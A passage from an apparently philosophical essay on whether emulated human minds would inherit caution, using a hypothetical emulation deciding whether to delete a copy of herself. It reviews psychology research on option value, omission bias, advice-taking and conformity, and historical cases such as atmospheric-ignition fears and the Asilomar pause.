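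If Weatherson is right, we cannot assume that the forest planner's reasons for waiting carry over to Ines. But the optimists could still be right that cautious people tend to bring about better outcomes, even if an incautious person who gets lucky has done nothing wrong.

### Gut feeling as the brake

Dai had raised the game in reply to Vladimir Slepnev, who thinks that reflection is the unsafe part of human morality and that low-level instincts keep it in check. Slepnev's example is someone whose grand theory of society requires killing a whole class of people to bring about a golden age, but who feels in his gut that killing so many people is wrong. The example is strong because people have acted on such theories. On this view, Ines should stop if the idea of deletion repels her, even if she hasn't worked out whether deletion is killing.

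But it might not repel her. Deleting a copy involves no blood or body, only a command she has used on thousands of ordinary files. Dai's creatures might look like cartoons. Emulations may therefore feel no instinctive revulsion in the cases where they would most need a warning.

Dai agreed that reflection often goes wrong but saw no alternative to learning to do it better, and later suggested using instinct and deliberate reasoning as safety checks on each other. That seems better than relying on either alone. Disgust at mass killing can stop people from acting on a bad theory when the victims are recognisably people, but when the victims are emulated minds stored as files, someone may need to reason to recognise that killing them is wrong. Slepnev's brake also already contains a moral view, since a horror of killing is a judgment about killing even if the person who feels it can't defend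 it.

### How much morality caution needs

The optimists have to show that rough moral beliefs are enough for a person who has no object-level answer. They don't have to show that caution works in someone with no moral beliefs, because people have plenty of them and a faithful emulation would have the same ones.

A player can sometimes decide whether to save a game without knowing whether the creatures in it matter. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that they do, and saving the game costs as much as a cup of coffee. Saving it is worthwhile if losing creatures that matter would be more than five times as bad as losing the coffee. She doesn't have to know exactly how much worse it would be, but she does have to believe that the creatures might matter. Someone who was certain that software can't matter wouldn't pay to save the game.

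Sunstein's own repair of the precautionary principle has this form. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he recommends that when a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should pay for an option to prevent it later, with the amount depending on the details. In *Precautions & nature* (2008), he also accepts the weakest versions of the principle, such as the idea that a lack of decisive evidence doesn't excuse failing to protect people. Under such a rule, the player still has a choice to make, but can't delete the game merely because nobody has proved that the creatures are sentient.

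Some losses also matter under nearly every moral view. If a flourishing species were deleted without a saved copy, someone who cares about happiness and someone who cares about irreplaceable knowledge would both regret it. If the creatures were miserable, the two would disagree about the deletion, but they could still agree to a pause if they trusted whoever kept the file.

Caution therefore needs much less than a moral theory. A person can use it if she has some idea of who might be harmed and which harms would be worst, and knows someone with better judgment than hers. People usually know this much in everyday life, and it would be enough to make Ines save her copy before asking for advice. It is not enough for identical copies or for saved states that nobody will restart, because people don't know what would count as a harm in those cases. Someone who knew only that an emulation was cautious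 couldn't predict whether it would keep a thousand duplicates running or switch off all but one.

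## Do people keep options open and avoid irreversible acts?

An emulation can inherit caution only if the person it copies is cautious. People can keep options open and avoid irreversible acts without anyone else's cooperation, so psychologists can study these habits by giving one person at a time a simple choice. In such experiments, people usually lean towards caution. But they also make sacrifices for options that are worth nothing to them, and they often care more about whether they would cause a harm than about how large it is.

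### Paying for open doors

Shin and Ariely (2004), in *Keeping Doors Open*, paid people to play a computer game with three doors, each leading to a room where every click earned a few cents. Players had 100 clicks, and moving to another room used one. In the first experiment, with 157 people, some players had permanent doors. For the others, a door shrank whenever they clicked somewhere else, and it vanished for good if they went 15 clicks without visiting it. Players with permanent doors changed rooms 7.5 times on average and gave up 8% of what they could have earned. Players with shrinking doors changed rooms 16.7 times and gave up 14%.

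All the rooms paid the same on average, so the most profitable strategy was to pick one and stay there. The players didn't know this, though, and it makes sense to keep a room available until you know what it pays. In a second experiment, Shin and Ariely therefore told some players that the averages were equal. Once players know this, a spare room has no option value if they only want to earn as much as possible. Shrinking doors still made people move more. In a third experiment, they did so even when each move cost an extra 3 cents.

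The fourth experiment is the most relevant to irreversibility. Some of its 91 players could bring back a vanished door for free, so losing one did them no harm. They still changed rooms 10.4 times on average, compared with 6.1 for players whose doors never vanished and 12.8 for players who could never get a lost door back. Shin and Ariely conclude that people mainly wanted to avoid the unpleasantness of a loss and cared less about being free to choose later. Each group had only about 18 members, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect of making a loss permanent.

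Players take some account of how useful an option is. *Foraging for Alternatives* (Neth, Engelmann and Mayrhofer, 2014) replaced the rooms with slot machines in imaginary casinos and had 63 students play. In a casino whose machines supposedly kept paying the same, the threat of losing a machine raised the average number of moves from 5.5 to 8.9. The threat had the largest effect where rumour said that machines paid less the longer someone played, which is where a spare machine would be most useful. In a similar game in *When to Walk Away* (Ejova, Navarro and Perfors, 2009), players gave up poor rooms more readily when the rooms were easier to tell apart, according to Neth and colleagues.

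### Choices people can take back

For *Decisions and Revisions* (2002), Gilbert and Ebert taught 64 Harvard students to take and print photographs. Each student made two prints and had to give one up. Some could swap the prints during the next few days, and the others could not. Students who couldn't swap came to like their print more, relative to the other one, than students who could. Students who only predicted their feelings expected no such difference.

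A second study, with art posters, gave a similar result even though students learned only after choosing a poster whether they could exchange it. When Gilbert and Ebert described that study to 89 other students, 66.3% said they would rather be in the group that could exchange posters. The comparisons of satisfaction used groups of 12 to 15 people, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

Gilbert and Ebert explain this by saying that people stuck with an outcome look for its good side, while people who can still change it keep looking for faults. Liking a poster is not a moral judgment, but if the same thing happens with moral choices, Ines might feel more at peace after deleting her copy than after storing it. Her peace of mind would then be poor evidence that the deletion was right. A stored copy might keep bothering her, which is unpleasant but useful while the question is unsettled.

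### The pull of the present

In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) gave questionnaires to 486 unpaid students. In one question, students imagined they had inherited money and chose among several investments. In another version, much of the inheritance was already in one of those investments. Students were generally more likely to choose an option when it was already in place. Samuelson and Zeckhauser estimate that if a group would split evenly between two options presented neutrally, 59% would choose whichever one was already in place. The effect was weaker when people had a strong preference.

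This is not quite a habit of avoiding irreversible acts, because a student who sold the inherited shares could buy them back, and the taxes and fees in the question are insignificant.

Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the questions online in two rounds, with 311 and 316 people. They found the same preference for the status quo in choices about a safety budget, investments and college jobs, but little sign of it in the choice of a car's colour. A buyer can change the colour just by telling the dealer, and she knows what she will get, but moving to another college could bring problems that the question doesn't mention. Some of the apparent status quo bias may therefore be ordinary prudence.

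Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues (2023), in *Defaults versus framing*, came closer to testing permanence. They asked 1,920 people to imagine moving to a new state and deciding whether to be organ donors. When the form had "yes" already selected, 73.5% agreed to donate, compared with 62.5% when "no" was selected. In the 2003 experiment they were repeating, the figures were 82% and 42%. They also cite a 2019 meta-analysis in which preselected options influenced consumer choices more than environmental ones.

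Chandrashekar and colleagues told some of these people that their consent would last only three years. Of this group, 70.3% agreed, compared with 65.8% of people who were told no duration, but the difference was not statistically significant. The comparison is imperfect because people who are told no duration may assume they can withdraw later. Still, if people cared a lot about permanence, a time limit should have made a clearer difference.

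### Deaths from doing nothing

Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, described a disease that kills 10 in every 10,000 children and a vaccine that prevents it but also kills some children. They asked 53 students how many vaccine deaths per 10,000 children the government should tolerate in a compulsory programme. Any number below 10 saves lives overall. Yet 23% would tolerate none, 57% set a limit between 1 and 8, and only 9% set it at 9 or 10. When the vaccine killed only children whom the disease would have killed anyway, 47% accepted 9 deaths.

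Death is irreversible whether the disease or the vaccine causes it. Someone who wanted as few irreversible losses as possible would accept the vaccine at any rate below 10. The reluctant students were avoiding irreversible acts, and following their advice would have led to more deaths. One student admitted that it sounded strange but said they would have felt more responsible if the child died from the vaccine than from the flu.

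The size of the risk mattered surprisingly little. In another experiment, 40 students said how deadly the flu would have to be before they vaccinated their own child. When the vaccine killed 10 children in 100,000, their average answer was 2,584 flu deaths in 100,000. When it killed 1,000, the average was 10,693. Although the vaccine was a hundred times as deadly in the second case, the average answer was only about four times as high. A few very large answers may have inflated these averages, but even an answer of 100 in the first case would mean the flu had to be ten times as deadly as the vaccine.

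Ritov and Baron also tested how people respond to missing information. On average, students would vaccinate their own child if the vaccine killed no more than about 5.5 in 10,000. That limit fell to about 4.4 when they read that only certain children were susceptible to the side effects and that no test could identify them, and to 3.2 when the description added that a chemical in the body made those children susceptible. The overall risk was the same each time. The students became more hesitant because of information they could never get, unlike the planner in the forest example, who waits for a survey that will arrive.

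The missing information also affected choices in only one direction. Reading that only some children were susceptible to the flu didn't make students more willing to vaccinate. Similarly, Ines might hesitate to pause any copies if she heard that pausing harms an unknown few, but might still leave them on if she heard that an unknown few suffer while running.

Ritov and Baron, in *Status-quo and omission biases*, used scenarios in which things would change unless someone acted, and people still preferred not to act. The preference for the status quo is therefore partly a reluctance to act. That reluctance could be dangerous in an emulation running a hospital or a power grid, where things go wrong if no one intervenes.

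Baron and Ritov, in *Reference points and omission bias*, found that people always thought worse of acts than of omissions when these led to the worse outcome, but that this difference shrank or reversed when they led to the better outcome. Connolly and Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, question whether the vaccination studies show either an omission or a bias.

### Caution or attachment?

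In 2006 Bostrom and Ord proposed the reversal test, a way to tell reasoned caution from mere attachment to the present. If someone opposes a treatment that would make people slightly more intelligent, the test is to ask her whether making them slightly less intelligent would be good. If she opposes that too, she must think the present level happens to be about right, and she should explain why. She may have a good reason, for example that any change would be risky or expensive. If she can't give one, she probably prefers the present level only because it is the one we have.

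One of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's questions suits this test. They asked 58 students to imagine running a firm in an older building and to say how much extra rent they would pay to move to a newer, more convenient one. Another 75 students imagined the firm in the newer building and said how large a rent cut they would need to move to the older one. In both cases, the new landlord would cover the moving expenses. On average, the first group would pay an extra 10.1% of the newer building's rent, while the second wanted a cut of 22.4% of that rent.

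Going by these averages, if the older building were 15% cheaper, a firm in either building would stay where it was, so the merits of the buildings can't explain both decisions. The students might have been thinking of lost working days or confused clients, which the landlord wouldn't pay for. If those concerns don't explain the whole gap, the rest is attachment. Because different students answered the two versions, the test shows a tendency in the group but not which students had it.

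Ines's reason for saving her copy's state passes the test. If she keeps the state today, she can still erase it tomorrow, but if she erases it she can't get it back, whichever option her software selects by default. But if she has three duplicates running and refuses either to start a fourth or to stop the third, she seems to think that three is the ideal number. She could explain her refusal by saying that an existing duplicate has a claim to continue, while a merely possible one has no claim to exist. But that is a moral view, and caution was supposed to let her do without one.

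The test could be much more precise with emulations. A student who has answered one version of the office question will remember it when she reads the other. Researchers could start an emulation twice from the same saved state and give each run a different version, but this would raise the questions about copies that Ines can't answer.

### Would anyone notice that the case is new?

In nearly all these experiments, someone asks the participant a question. Samuelson and Zeckhauser point out that in ordinary life people may not realise they have a decision to make, in which case things stay as they are. This is a problem for the optimists' first premise, that people can tell when a case is new.

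Samuelson and Zeckhauser describe a small German town that had to move because the government wanted the coal under it. Planners offered scores of layouts for the new site, but the townspeople chose one very much like the old town, whose winding streets had developed over centuries without a plan. They must have known that moving a whole town was unusual. They may have chosen the layout because they loved their streets, but they may also have treated a new problem as one their ancestors had already solved.

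The psychologist Abraham Luchins showed something similar in the 1940s with puzzles about measuring water. With jars that hold 21, 127 and 3 units, a person can measure 100 by filling the largest and pouring off the first jar once and the third jar twice. After several of these puzzles, Luchins gave people jars of 23, 49 and 3 and asked for 20. The old method works, but filling the first jar and pouring off 3 is easier. Most people used the old method anyway. Many then failed a puzzle that could be solved only with the easier method, although people without the practice found it simple.

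Experts can make the same mistake. Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet showed strong chess players a position that contained a well-known winning pattern and a shorter, less familiar win. Players who had found the familiar pattern said they were looking for something better, and sincerely believed they were searching with an open mind, but their eyes kept returning to the squares in that pattern.

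People can't reliably tell from how certain they feel whether they might be wrong, either. Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff compared how sure people were of their answers with how often they were right, and found the greatest overconfidence on the hardest questions. Those questions at least had known answers, unlike the one about Ines's copy.

These findings concern puzzles, chess and general knowledge, so they don't show how often people overlook a new moral problem. They do suggest that people recognise an unfamiliar object more easily than an unfamiliar problem that looks like an old one. Ines is a lawyer, and her copy agreed at nine o'clock to an hour's work, so ten o'clock may look to the copy like the end of a contract. The first premise is more likely to hold on an emulation's first day inside a computer, when everything is strange, than when the emulation faces a decision like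 those in its old job.

### From students to emulations

Most participants in the original experiments were students at American universities, choosing for a few cents, a poster or nothing. People might be more careful when they have more to lose. But they also tend to keep existing arrangements when real money is at stake. Xiao and colleagues describe a study of car insurance in two states. In Pennsylvania, where drivers had the full right to sue unless they gave it up for a lower premium, 75% kept it. In New Jersey, where drivers had to pay extra for that right, only 20% bought it.

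Samuelson and Zeckhauser argue that laboratory studies may understate people's preference for the status quo, because people outside the laboratory have habits and past decisions to defend. That is plausible for insurance and jobs, but less clear for an emulation's first moral choices, which have no established arrangement to return to. The insurance customers also knew what they were buying and could usually change it later, whereas Ines doesn't know whether she would be harming anyone.

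The experiments are therefore better evidence of the kinds of mistakes cautious people make than of how often an emulation would make them. People also varied widely around the averages. Some students would not accept a single death from a vaccine that saved many more children, while others accepted almost any number of deaths as long as the vaccine saved lives overall. About a third of the students in the poster survey preferred a choice they could not reverse. An emulation would copy one person, so its makers would need to find out how that person behaves, which they could do before the scan.

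## Do people defer and seek agreement when they are unsure?

A person can keep an option open on her own, but to defer or seek agreement she needs other people, whose judgment may be no better than hers. Experiments suggest that people who are unsure listen to others but are poor at telling whose opinion deserves attention.

### How far advice moves people

Psychologists usually study deference with numbers. A participant makes an estimate, sees an adviser's estimate of the same thing, and then gives a final answer. The weight of advice is how far she moves, as a share of the distance between her and the adviser:

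weight of advice = |final answer − first answer| / |advice − first answer|

A weight of 0 means that she ignored the adviser, and 1 means that she adopted the advice completely.

Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 students to date fifteen historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal, and paid them a bonus for accuracy. After seeing an adviser's answer, students moved an average of about 27% of the way toward it, which is a weight of 0.27. For example, a student who first said 1905 and learned that her adviser said 1830 would move 20 of the 75 years, to 1885. The advisers were other students, about as accurate as the participants, so a weight near 0.5 would have been reasonable.

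The canal opened in 1869. The student's first answer was 36 years too late and her adviser's was 39 years too early. Moving to 1885 reduces her error to 16 years, and averaging the two answers would have reduced it to less than two. The advice helps so much here because the two errors are in opposite directions. If the adviser had said 1940, any movement towards the advice would have made her answer worse.

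In the experiment, advice reduced the average error from 56 years to 45. Yaniv calculates that if people had given the advice roughly the best weight, accuracy would have improved by only another 3 to 6%. People can therefore get most of the benefit of a second opinion without deferring very much.

Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that people discount advice and that advisers can lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one. Bonaccio and Dalal (2006), in their review *Advice taking and decision-making*, count this discounting among the field's most robust findings. Across 129 samples with over 17,000 participants, people give advice an average weight of 0.39, which rises to 0.48 when experimenters describe the adviser as good.

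Yaniv's explanation is that people can recall their own reasons but don't know the adviser's. That would explain why the students who knew more history gave advice a weight of 0.20, while the others gave it 0.33. In a second experiment, the more knowledgeable students gave a weight of 0.33 to advice close to their own answer and 0.17 to advice far from it. Ignoring a wild guess about the Suez Canal is often sensible. But if Ines thinks of her copy as a file, the view that it is a person will seem very far off to her, and she will be inclined to dismiss the opinion she most needs to consider.

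Asking more people may not help much. Yaniv (2012) reports that participants give other people's opinions about the same total weight whether they see two, four or eight.

### Advice about right and wrong

In *Why don’t we trust moral testimony?*, Andow (2019) tested whether people treat moral questions differently from factual ones. Of 301 participants, some imagined relying solely on a friend's word that a painting was large, and others on a friend's word that an action was immoral. They then rated whether they would know it, from −100 (definitely not) to 100 (definitely). The average was 47 for the painting and −22 for the action. When they imagined learning the same things from their own experience, the averages were 46 for the painting and 37 for the action.

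People also think less of someone who defers on a moral question. Brick (2024), in *Deference to Moral Testimony and (In)Authenticity*, described a woman named Eleanor who enjoys meat but has begun to wonder whether eating it is wrong. A trustworthy friend tells her that it is. In one version Eleanor thinks the matter through and becomes a vegetarian, and in the other she becomes one simply because she believes her friend. In a study of nearly 900 people, participants rated how positively they felt about Eleanor on a seven-point scale. She averaged 4.81 when she thought for herself and 4.11 when she deferred. When the question was how to cook meat, she averaged 4.94 in both cases.

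These answers show what people think of moral deference, but people defer anyway. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) gave people in Britain everyday dilemmas. In one, someone has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds a buyer offering $300. In an experiment, 490 people answered, read a chatbot's advice and answered again. Their answers changed by an average of 18.5 points on a 100-point scale.

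Before giving the advice, the chatbot had answered some other questions for the participants. Half of them got absurd answers, such as a recommendation of interpretive dance and potted plants for someone whose teammates weren't doing their share. These participants trusted the chatbot less, but its advice about the dilemma influenced them about as much as it influenced the others. In a further experiment with 663 people, a bare recommendation was as persuasive as one with good reasons. Only ridiculous reasons, such as the claim that laptops become sentient, pushed people the other way. Landes and colleagues suggest that people accept moral advice if it seems good enough at a glance.

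People seem to make this mistake with human advisers too. In another of their experiments, the same advice swayed participants equally whether they thought it came from a chatbot or a philosopher, and Wolff likewise found no meaningful difference between human and AI advisers. People may also follow advice partly to avoid disapproval, since Hanson, Starr and colleagues found that people blame someone more for a moral decision if she ignored advice.

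*ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment* reports that advice shifted people's views on whether to sacrifice one life to save five, a question they might think harder about than which laptop to buy. The study kept only the 41% of participants who could correctly say who had advised them and what the advice was, and nobody's life depended on their answers. The willingness to defer still seems real enough for an emulation to inherit, but the evidence that people defer to the right adviser is much weaker.

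### Should anyone defer on a moral question?

Eleanor is an example from the philosopher Alison Hills, who thinks Eleanor is wrong to take her friend's word on a moral question. In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) has no objection to trusting a friend about whether animals can suffer. But it seems important for Eleanor to make up her own mind about whether it is permissible to eat them, partly because a friend's word gives her knowledge without understanding. *Rage against the authority machines* draws on Hills to argue that people who understand why something is wrong can handle new situations better. If a judge tells Ines only that deleting her copy after an hour is wrong, she won't know what to do about a copy that has run for five minutes.

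Sarah McGrath thinks people who believe in moral facts need to explain why asking someone else for a moral answer seems stranger than asking a geographer about geography. If there were deep moral facts that are hard to discover, some people would presumably be better at discovering them, and asking those people should seem no stranger than asking the geographer.

David Enoch defends deference by pointing to the risk to other people. If a friend is more likely than Ines to be right, refusing to defer makes her more likely to wrong somebody. Her wish to work out the answer herself is a poor excuse for putting someone else at that risk. *Testimony and moral understanding* (2013) makes a smaller concession to Hills by allowing that relying on someone's word may be less than ideal without being bad.

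Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, points out that people take moral advice all the time. In one of her examples, Susan's friends are playing pranks on a new girl in class. Susan can't tell whether it is teasing or bullying, so she asks another friend. Sliwa gives two good reasons for asking. Susan may be biased because she wants to think well of her friends, and the adviser may not share that bias. The adviser may also have had more practice at telling such cases apart, as an experienced doctor has with X-rays.

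Practice helps little in a case nobody has met. But Sliwa's other reason still applies. Ines saves money by deleting the copy and would have to live with what she had done if deletion were killing, so she has two motives for deciding that it isn't. Someone with nothing to gain could notice these motives without knowing anything special about copies. Enoch's argument, however, depends on the adviser being more reliable, which Ines can't establish.

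Ines could also use advice without deferring. *Policy-Development and Deference to Moral Experts* distinguishes adopting an expert's verdict from weighing the expert's argument. Weighing the argument would give her some of the understanding Hills wants her to have, and it would work even if the adviser weren't an expert. The laptop experiments suggest this would take her deliberate effort.

### Imagined agreement and agreement under pressure

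Someone who wants agreement has to find out what others think, but people tend to assume that others already share their view, which psychologists call the false consensus effect. In 1977 Lee Ross, David Greene and Pamela House asked students to walk around campus wearing a large advertising sign. Those who agreed guessed that 62% of other students would do it, while those who refused guessed 33%.

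Robyn Dawes objected that assuming others would choose as you do is partly good reasoning, because your own choice is some evidence of what people like you would do. But Joachim Krueger and Russell Clement later found that people kept giving their own answer extra weight even after seeing other people's answers. If Ines is comfortable with deletion, she may assume that most people would be too, and so never ask anyone.

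People who do learn that they are in a minority often go along with the majority. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, participants had to say which of three lines was as long as a fourth, after several actors had given the same wrong answer. Participants gave the actors' answer about 37% of the time, though people hardly ever made the mistake on their own. When one actor gave the right answer, participants conformed about a quarter as often. In a Swiss replication with 210 people, published by Axel Franzen and Sebastian Mader in 2023, participants followed the actors 33% of the time, or 25% when correct answers earned money. When the questions were about political opinions, they followed the actors 38% of the time.

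People also conform in their moral judgments, though less consistently. Paruzel-Czachura and Wojciechowska had 120 people answer dilemmas about sacrificing someone to save others, either alone or on a video call with strangers who had been told what to say. The strangers influenced answers on half of the dilemmas.

Bostyn and Roets, in *An Asymmetric Moral Conformity Effect*, told people what most earlier participants had supposedly chosen. People conformed strongly to majorities that refused to sacrifice others but hardly at all to majorities that accepted it. Bostyn and Roets suggest that people don't want to look like someone who would sacrifice others. Hennig and Rebholz, in *Applying the Advice Taking Paradigm to Moral Cognition Research*, note that nobody recorded participants' views beforehand, so the experiment can't show who changed their mind. In Russian experiments, people conformed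 more to majorities that accepted the sacrifice. It is therefore unclear which kind of majority has more influence, but in both sets of experiments, false reports of strangers' choices shifted people's answers to life-and-death questions.

### Groups that correct mistakes and groups that magnify them

Conformity might do little harm if groups usually started near the truth and moved closer to it through discussion, as they sometimes do. Peter Wason devised a puzzle in which people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. David Moshman and Molly Geil found in 1998 that 9% of students solved a version of it alone, while 75% of small groups did. Once one member sees the answer, she can show the others why theirs is wrong. *Decision-making for a social world* makes the similar point that pairs of people combine numerical estimates well if they can exchange reasons.

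David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie studied questions on which nobody can give such a proof. They sorted about 60 people in Colorado into ten groups, half from liberal Boulder and half from conservative Colorado Springs. The groups discussed a climate treaty, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples, and each person privately recorded their views before and after. The Boulder groups became more liberal, the Colorado Springs groups became more conservative, and views within each group became more alike. When a like-minded group moves towards a more extreme version of its starting view, the shift is called group polarisation.

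Schkade and Sunstein found something similar in earlier work with Daniel Kahneman on about 500 mock juries. When the juries set damages to punish a company, 27% chose a sum at least as high as their harshest member had wanted before the discussion.

Discussion probably shifts people's views for several reasons. In a group from Boulder, most of the arguments will be liberal, so even a person who weighs them fairly will move left. People also want the others to think well of them, and they grow more confident when others agree. Talking may also make people more comfortable with breaking a moral rule. Keshmirian (2022) had people judge dilemmas alone, then in groups of four or five, then alone again. The groups were more willing than their members to approve of harming someone for the greater good, but the difference disappeared when people judged alone again.

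The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polls to allow discussion without this drift. The organisers invite a random sample of the public and send them briefing papers that people on different sides have checked for balance. Participants then talk in small mixed groups with a trained moderator, put questions to competing experts, and answer a private questionnaire. The groups don't have to reach a decision. In a 2019 American poll of more than 500 voters, Republican support for making undocumented immigrants go home before applying to stay fell from 79% to 40%. Democrats also moved away from some of their party's bolder proposals. Robert Luskin, Fishkin and their colleagues studied 21 deliberative polls and found that the small groups didn't regularly become more extreme.

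Groups tend to correct mistakes when members form their own views before discussion, those views differ, and someone who is right can show it. It also helps if disagreeing is easy, which a private vote or a single ally can ensure. Groups tend to magnify mistakes when everyone starts on the same side and can see how the others vote. Asking people to think harder about right and wrong does not replace these conditions. Kurschilgen (2023), in *Moral awareness polarizes people’s fairness judgments*, argues that when some people care most about equality and others about efficiency, reflection makes them less selfish but pushes their views of what is fair further apart.

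Even the deliberative polls show only that people moved, and often towards the middle. They don't show that people moved towards the truth.

### Morality as a status game

In his 2021 post "Morality is Scary", Wei Dai suspects that few people other than moral philosophers doubt their own moral views and want to correct them by reasoning. He argues that many AI researchers imagine this is true of people generally. To explain how everyone else comes to agree on morality, he draws on *The Status Game* by the journalist Will Storr, who describes morality largely as a way of earning standing in a group. People gain status by displaying the group's values and punishing those who don't share them. If members can rise by being stricter than their neighbours, the whole group can end up with values that none of them would have chosen, while sincerely believing those values are right.

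This is the most serious worry about seeking agreement, because agreement can be genuine, stable and unanimous without being evidence of anything. It would also be hard to fix by discussion. Wei Dai has since written that morality is "in large part a status game", and that people seldom say so because admitting that they play for status lowers their status. Emulations of such people would play the same game. If owning copies that gladly accept deletion became a mark of seriousness among emulated lawyers, everyone Ines respected might agree with her.

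Critics object that "status" is too vague to predict much, since it can explain both cruel norms and kind ones. That is a fair complaint about Storr's broadest claims, but the experiments on conformity and polarisation show people adjusting their moral answers to fit what others say, whether or not those claims hold.

A more hopeful reply is that status can also reward good behaviour. Scientists, for example, often gain standing by finding their rivals' mistakes. But this works best where an experiment can settle the dispute, which is rarely true of moral disputes. People might also manage without full agreement by bargaining over a few protections for everyone and otherwise living as they like, though they would still have to decide whether "everyone" includes copied minds.

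*The goal should be to cause the future to be great* gives a reason to expect less disagreement than Dai fears. Human brains are very similar, and people have come to agree widely on important questions, such as whether slavery is wrong, even though circumstances have pushed them in different directions. Differences in taste matter less, because each person can follow their own tastes. *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018) explains why this agreement might not extend to new cases. People learned their moral views from much the same everyday examples, so different moral systems agree in everyday life but disagree in extreme situations. Both can be right, since people can agree on familiar questions and still disagree on new ones. The agreement about slavery is evidence that people can converge on how to treat human beings, but enslaved people could argue and revolt, which a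 deleted copy can't do.

### When there is no expert

Suppose Ines asks five people whether she may delete the copy, and follows the majority. If each has a 60% chance of being right and they err independently, the majority is right about 68% of the time. If all five repeat what they learned from the same teacher, the majority is right 60% of the time, the same as if she had asked only one of them. If the case is so strange that each has only a 40% chance of being right, a majority of five independent advisers is right about 32% of the time, so consulting more people makes her more confident but also more likely to be wrong.

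She can't tell which of these situations she is in, but consulting other people can still help. She should look for people who don't profit from the deletion, ask each of them before they hear from one another, and give more weight to their arguments than to their verdicts. She should also ask the copy. Like her, it is hardly impartial, but it may know something about the past hour that nobody else does. Asking further copies of herself would add less, since they would tend to share her mistakes.

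If the answers differ, she learns that the question is still open, which is a good reason to save the copy's state. If everyone agrees that she may delete it, she learns less than she will probably think, because they all formed their ideas about death in a world without copies.

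## How have people acted when they faced a choice without precedent?

Participants in experiments on caution and advice risk a few cents, or the life of an imaginary stranger. A few groups of scientists have faced choices about as strange as Ines's with real lives at stake, and they left good records of how they decided.

### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In July 1942 Robert Oppenheimer gathered some physicists in Berkeley to study how an atomic bomb might work. One of them, Edward Teller, wondered whether the explosion could make the air so hot that nitrogen nuclei would fuse. Fusion releases energy, which might heat the neighbouring air until it fused too, and so on around the planet. Hans Bethe doubted this from the start, but Oppenheimer crossed half the country to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, about the possibility.

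The novelist Pearl Buck interviewed Compton in 1959. By her account, he thought it better to let the Nazis win than to risk ending humanity, and would have stopped the work if the chance of ignition had been above roughly three in a million. Bethe insisted there had never been any such chance. If Compton did set that limit, he was making a moral judgment. About 2.3 billion people were alive, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all comes to about 7,000 deaths on average, which was few by the standards of that war. Someone who also counted the people who might live later, as Bostrom does, would have set a far lower limit.

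Teller and Emil Konopinski compared the energy that fusion would add to the hot air with the energy the air would lose as nuclei passed heat to electrons and the electrons radiated it away. Even on pessimistic assumptions about how readily nitrogen fuses, the losses were larger than the gains. At the most dangerous temperature, far hotter than a fission bomb could make the air, the losses were still about 1.6 times the gains. The physicists reached this conclusion during the war, but Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin wrote the report in 1946, a year after the first test. Popular accounts often date it to six months before the test. Enrico Fermi was joking when he took bets in July 1945 on whether the test would destroy all life on Earth, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

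They were right, but the 1946 report still called further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. Bomb designers did get a later calculation badly wrong. They expected a 1954 test at Bikini Atoll to release the energy of about six million tons of TNT, but it released the energy of fifteen million tons because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would hardly react. The fallout sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

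Caution could work in 1942 because the uncertainty was about physics. Everyone involved wanted the atmosphere to survive, and they could study the danger without running the risk. But they didn't ask the billions of other people who shared that risk.

### Whether to drop it

No calculation could settle whether to use the atomic bomb on a city. In June 1945, seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck, argued against a surprise attack on Japan. They proposed showing the weapon to observers from many countries in a desert or on a barren island. Their main reason was to keep future options open. They argued that a surprise attack could destroy the trust countries would need to control nuclear weapons together, and that if an arms race was coming anyway, it was better to delay it.

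Four senior physicists, including Oppenheimer and Compton, advised the government that no demonstration was likely to end the war. They also said that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in political and military problems. In July the head of the Chicago laboratory polled 150 of its staff. Of these, 15% wanted the bomb used in the most militarily effective way, while 46% chose a "military demonstration" in Japan followed by a new chance to surrender. The wording left unclear whether such a demonstration could destroy a town, so either side could cite the 46% as support. Leo Szilard, who had sat on Franck's committee, then collected 70 signatures, including his own, on a petition to President Truman. The signers asked him not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused surrender terms announced in detail, and to weigh the moral responsibilities involved. The petition went through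 army channels and never reached Truman. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki three days later.

All four cautious dispositions appeared in this dispute, but they didn't settle it. Franck's group wanted to keep options open, avoid an irreversible act and seek international agreement. The senior physicists deferred to the government on politics. People who favoured using the bomb could also point to irreversible losses, since the war was killing thousands a day. Choosing between these positions required comparing deaths that summer with the danger of an arms race.

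### The biologists' pause

In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a species of bacteria that lives in the human gut. A cancer researcher, Robert Pollack, phoned to ask what would happen if the bacteria escaped. Berg asked other scientists, found that nobody could rule out a danger, and postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter asking biologists everywhere to hold off on some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. As far as anyone knows, all biologists complied, although no law required them to.

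The pause lasted until February 1975, when scientists met at Asilomar, California, to review the field and discuss its hazards, according to *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* reports that the participants agreed that researchers should plan containment as part of an experiment and match its strength to the estimated risk. Some experiments would need bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, and the most dangerous experiments would have to wait. The US National Institutes of Health issued detailed rules in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years, as researchers gained experience and the feared epidemics didn't occur.

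This case is the closest of these to the planner who waits for a survey of the forest, because the delay was short and people used what they learned from it.

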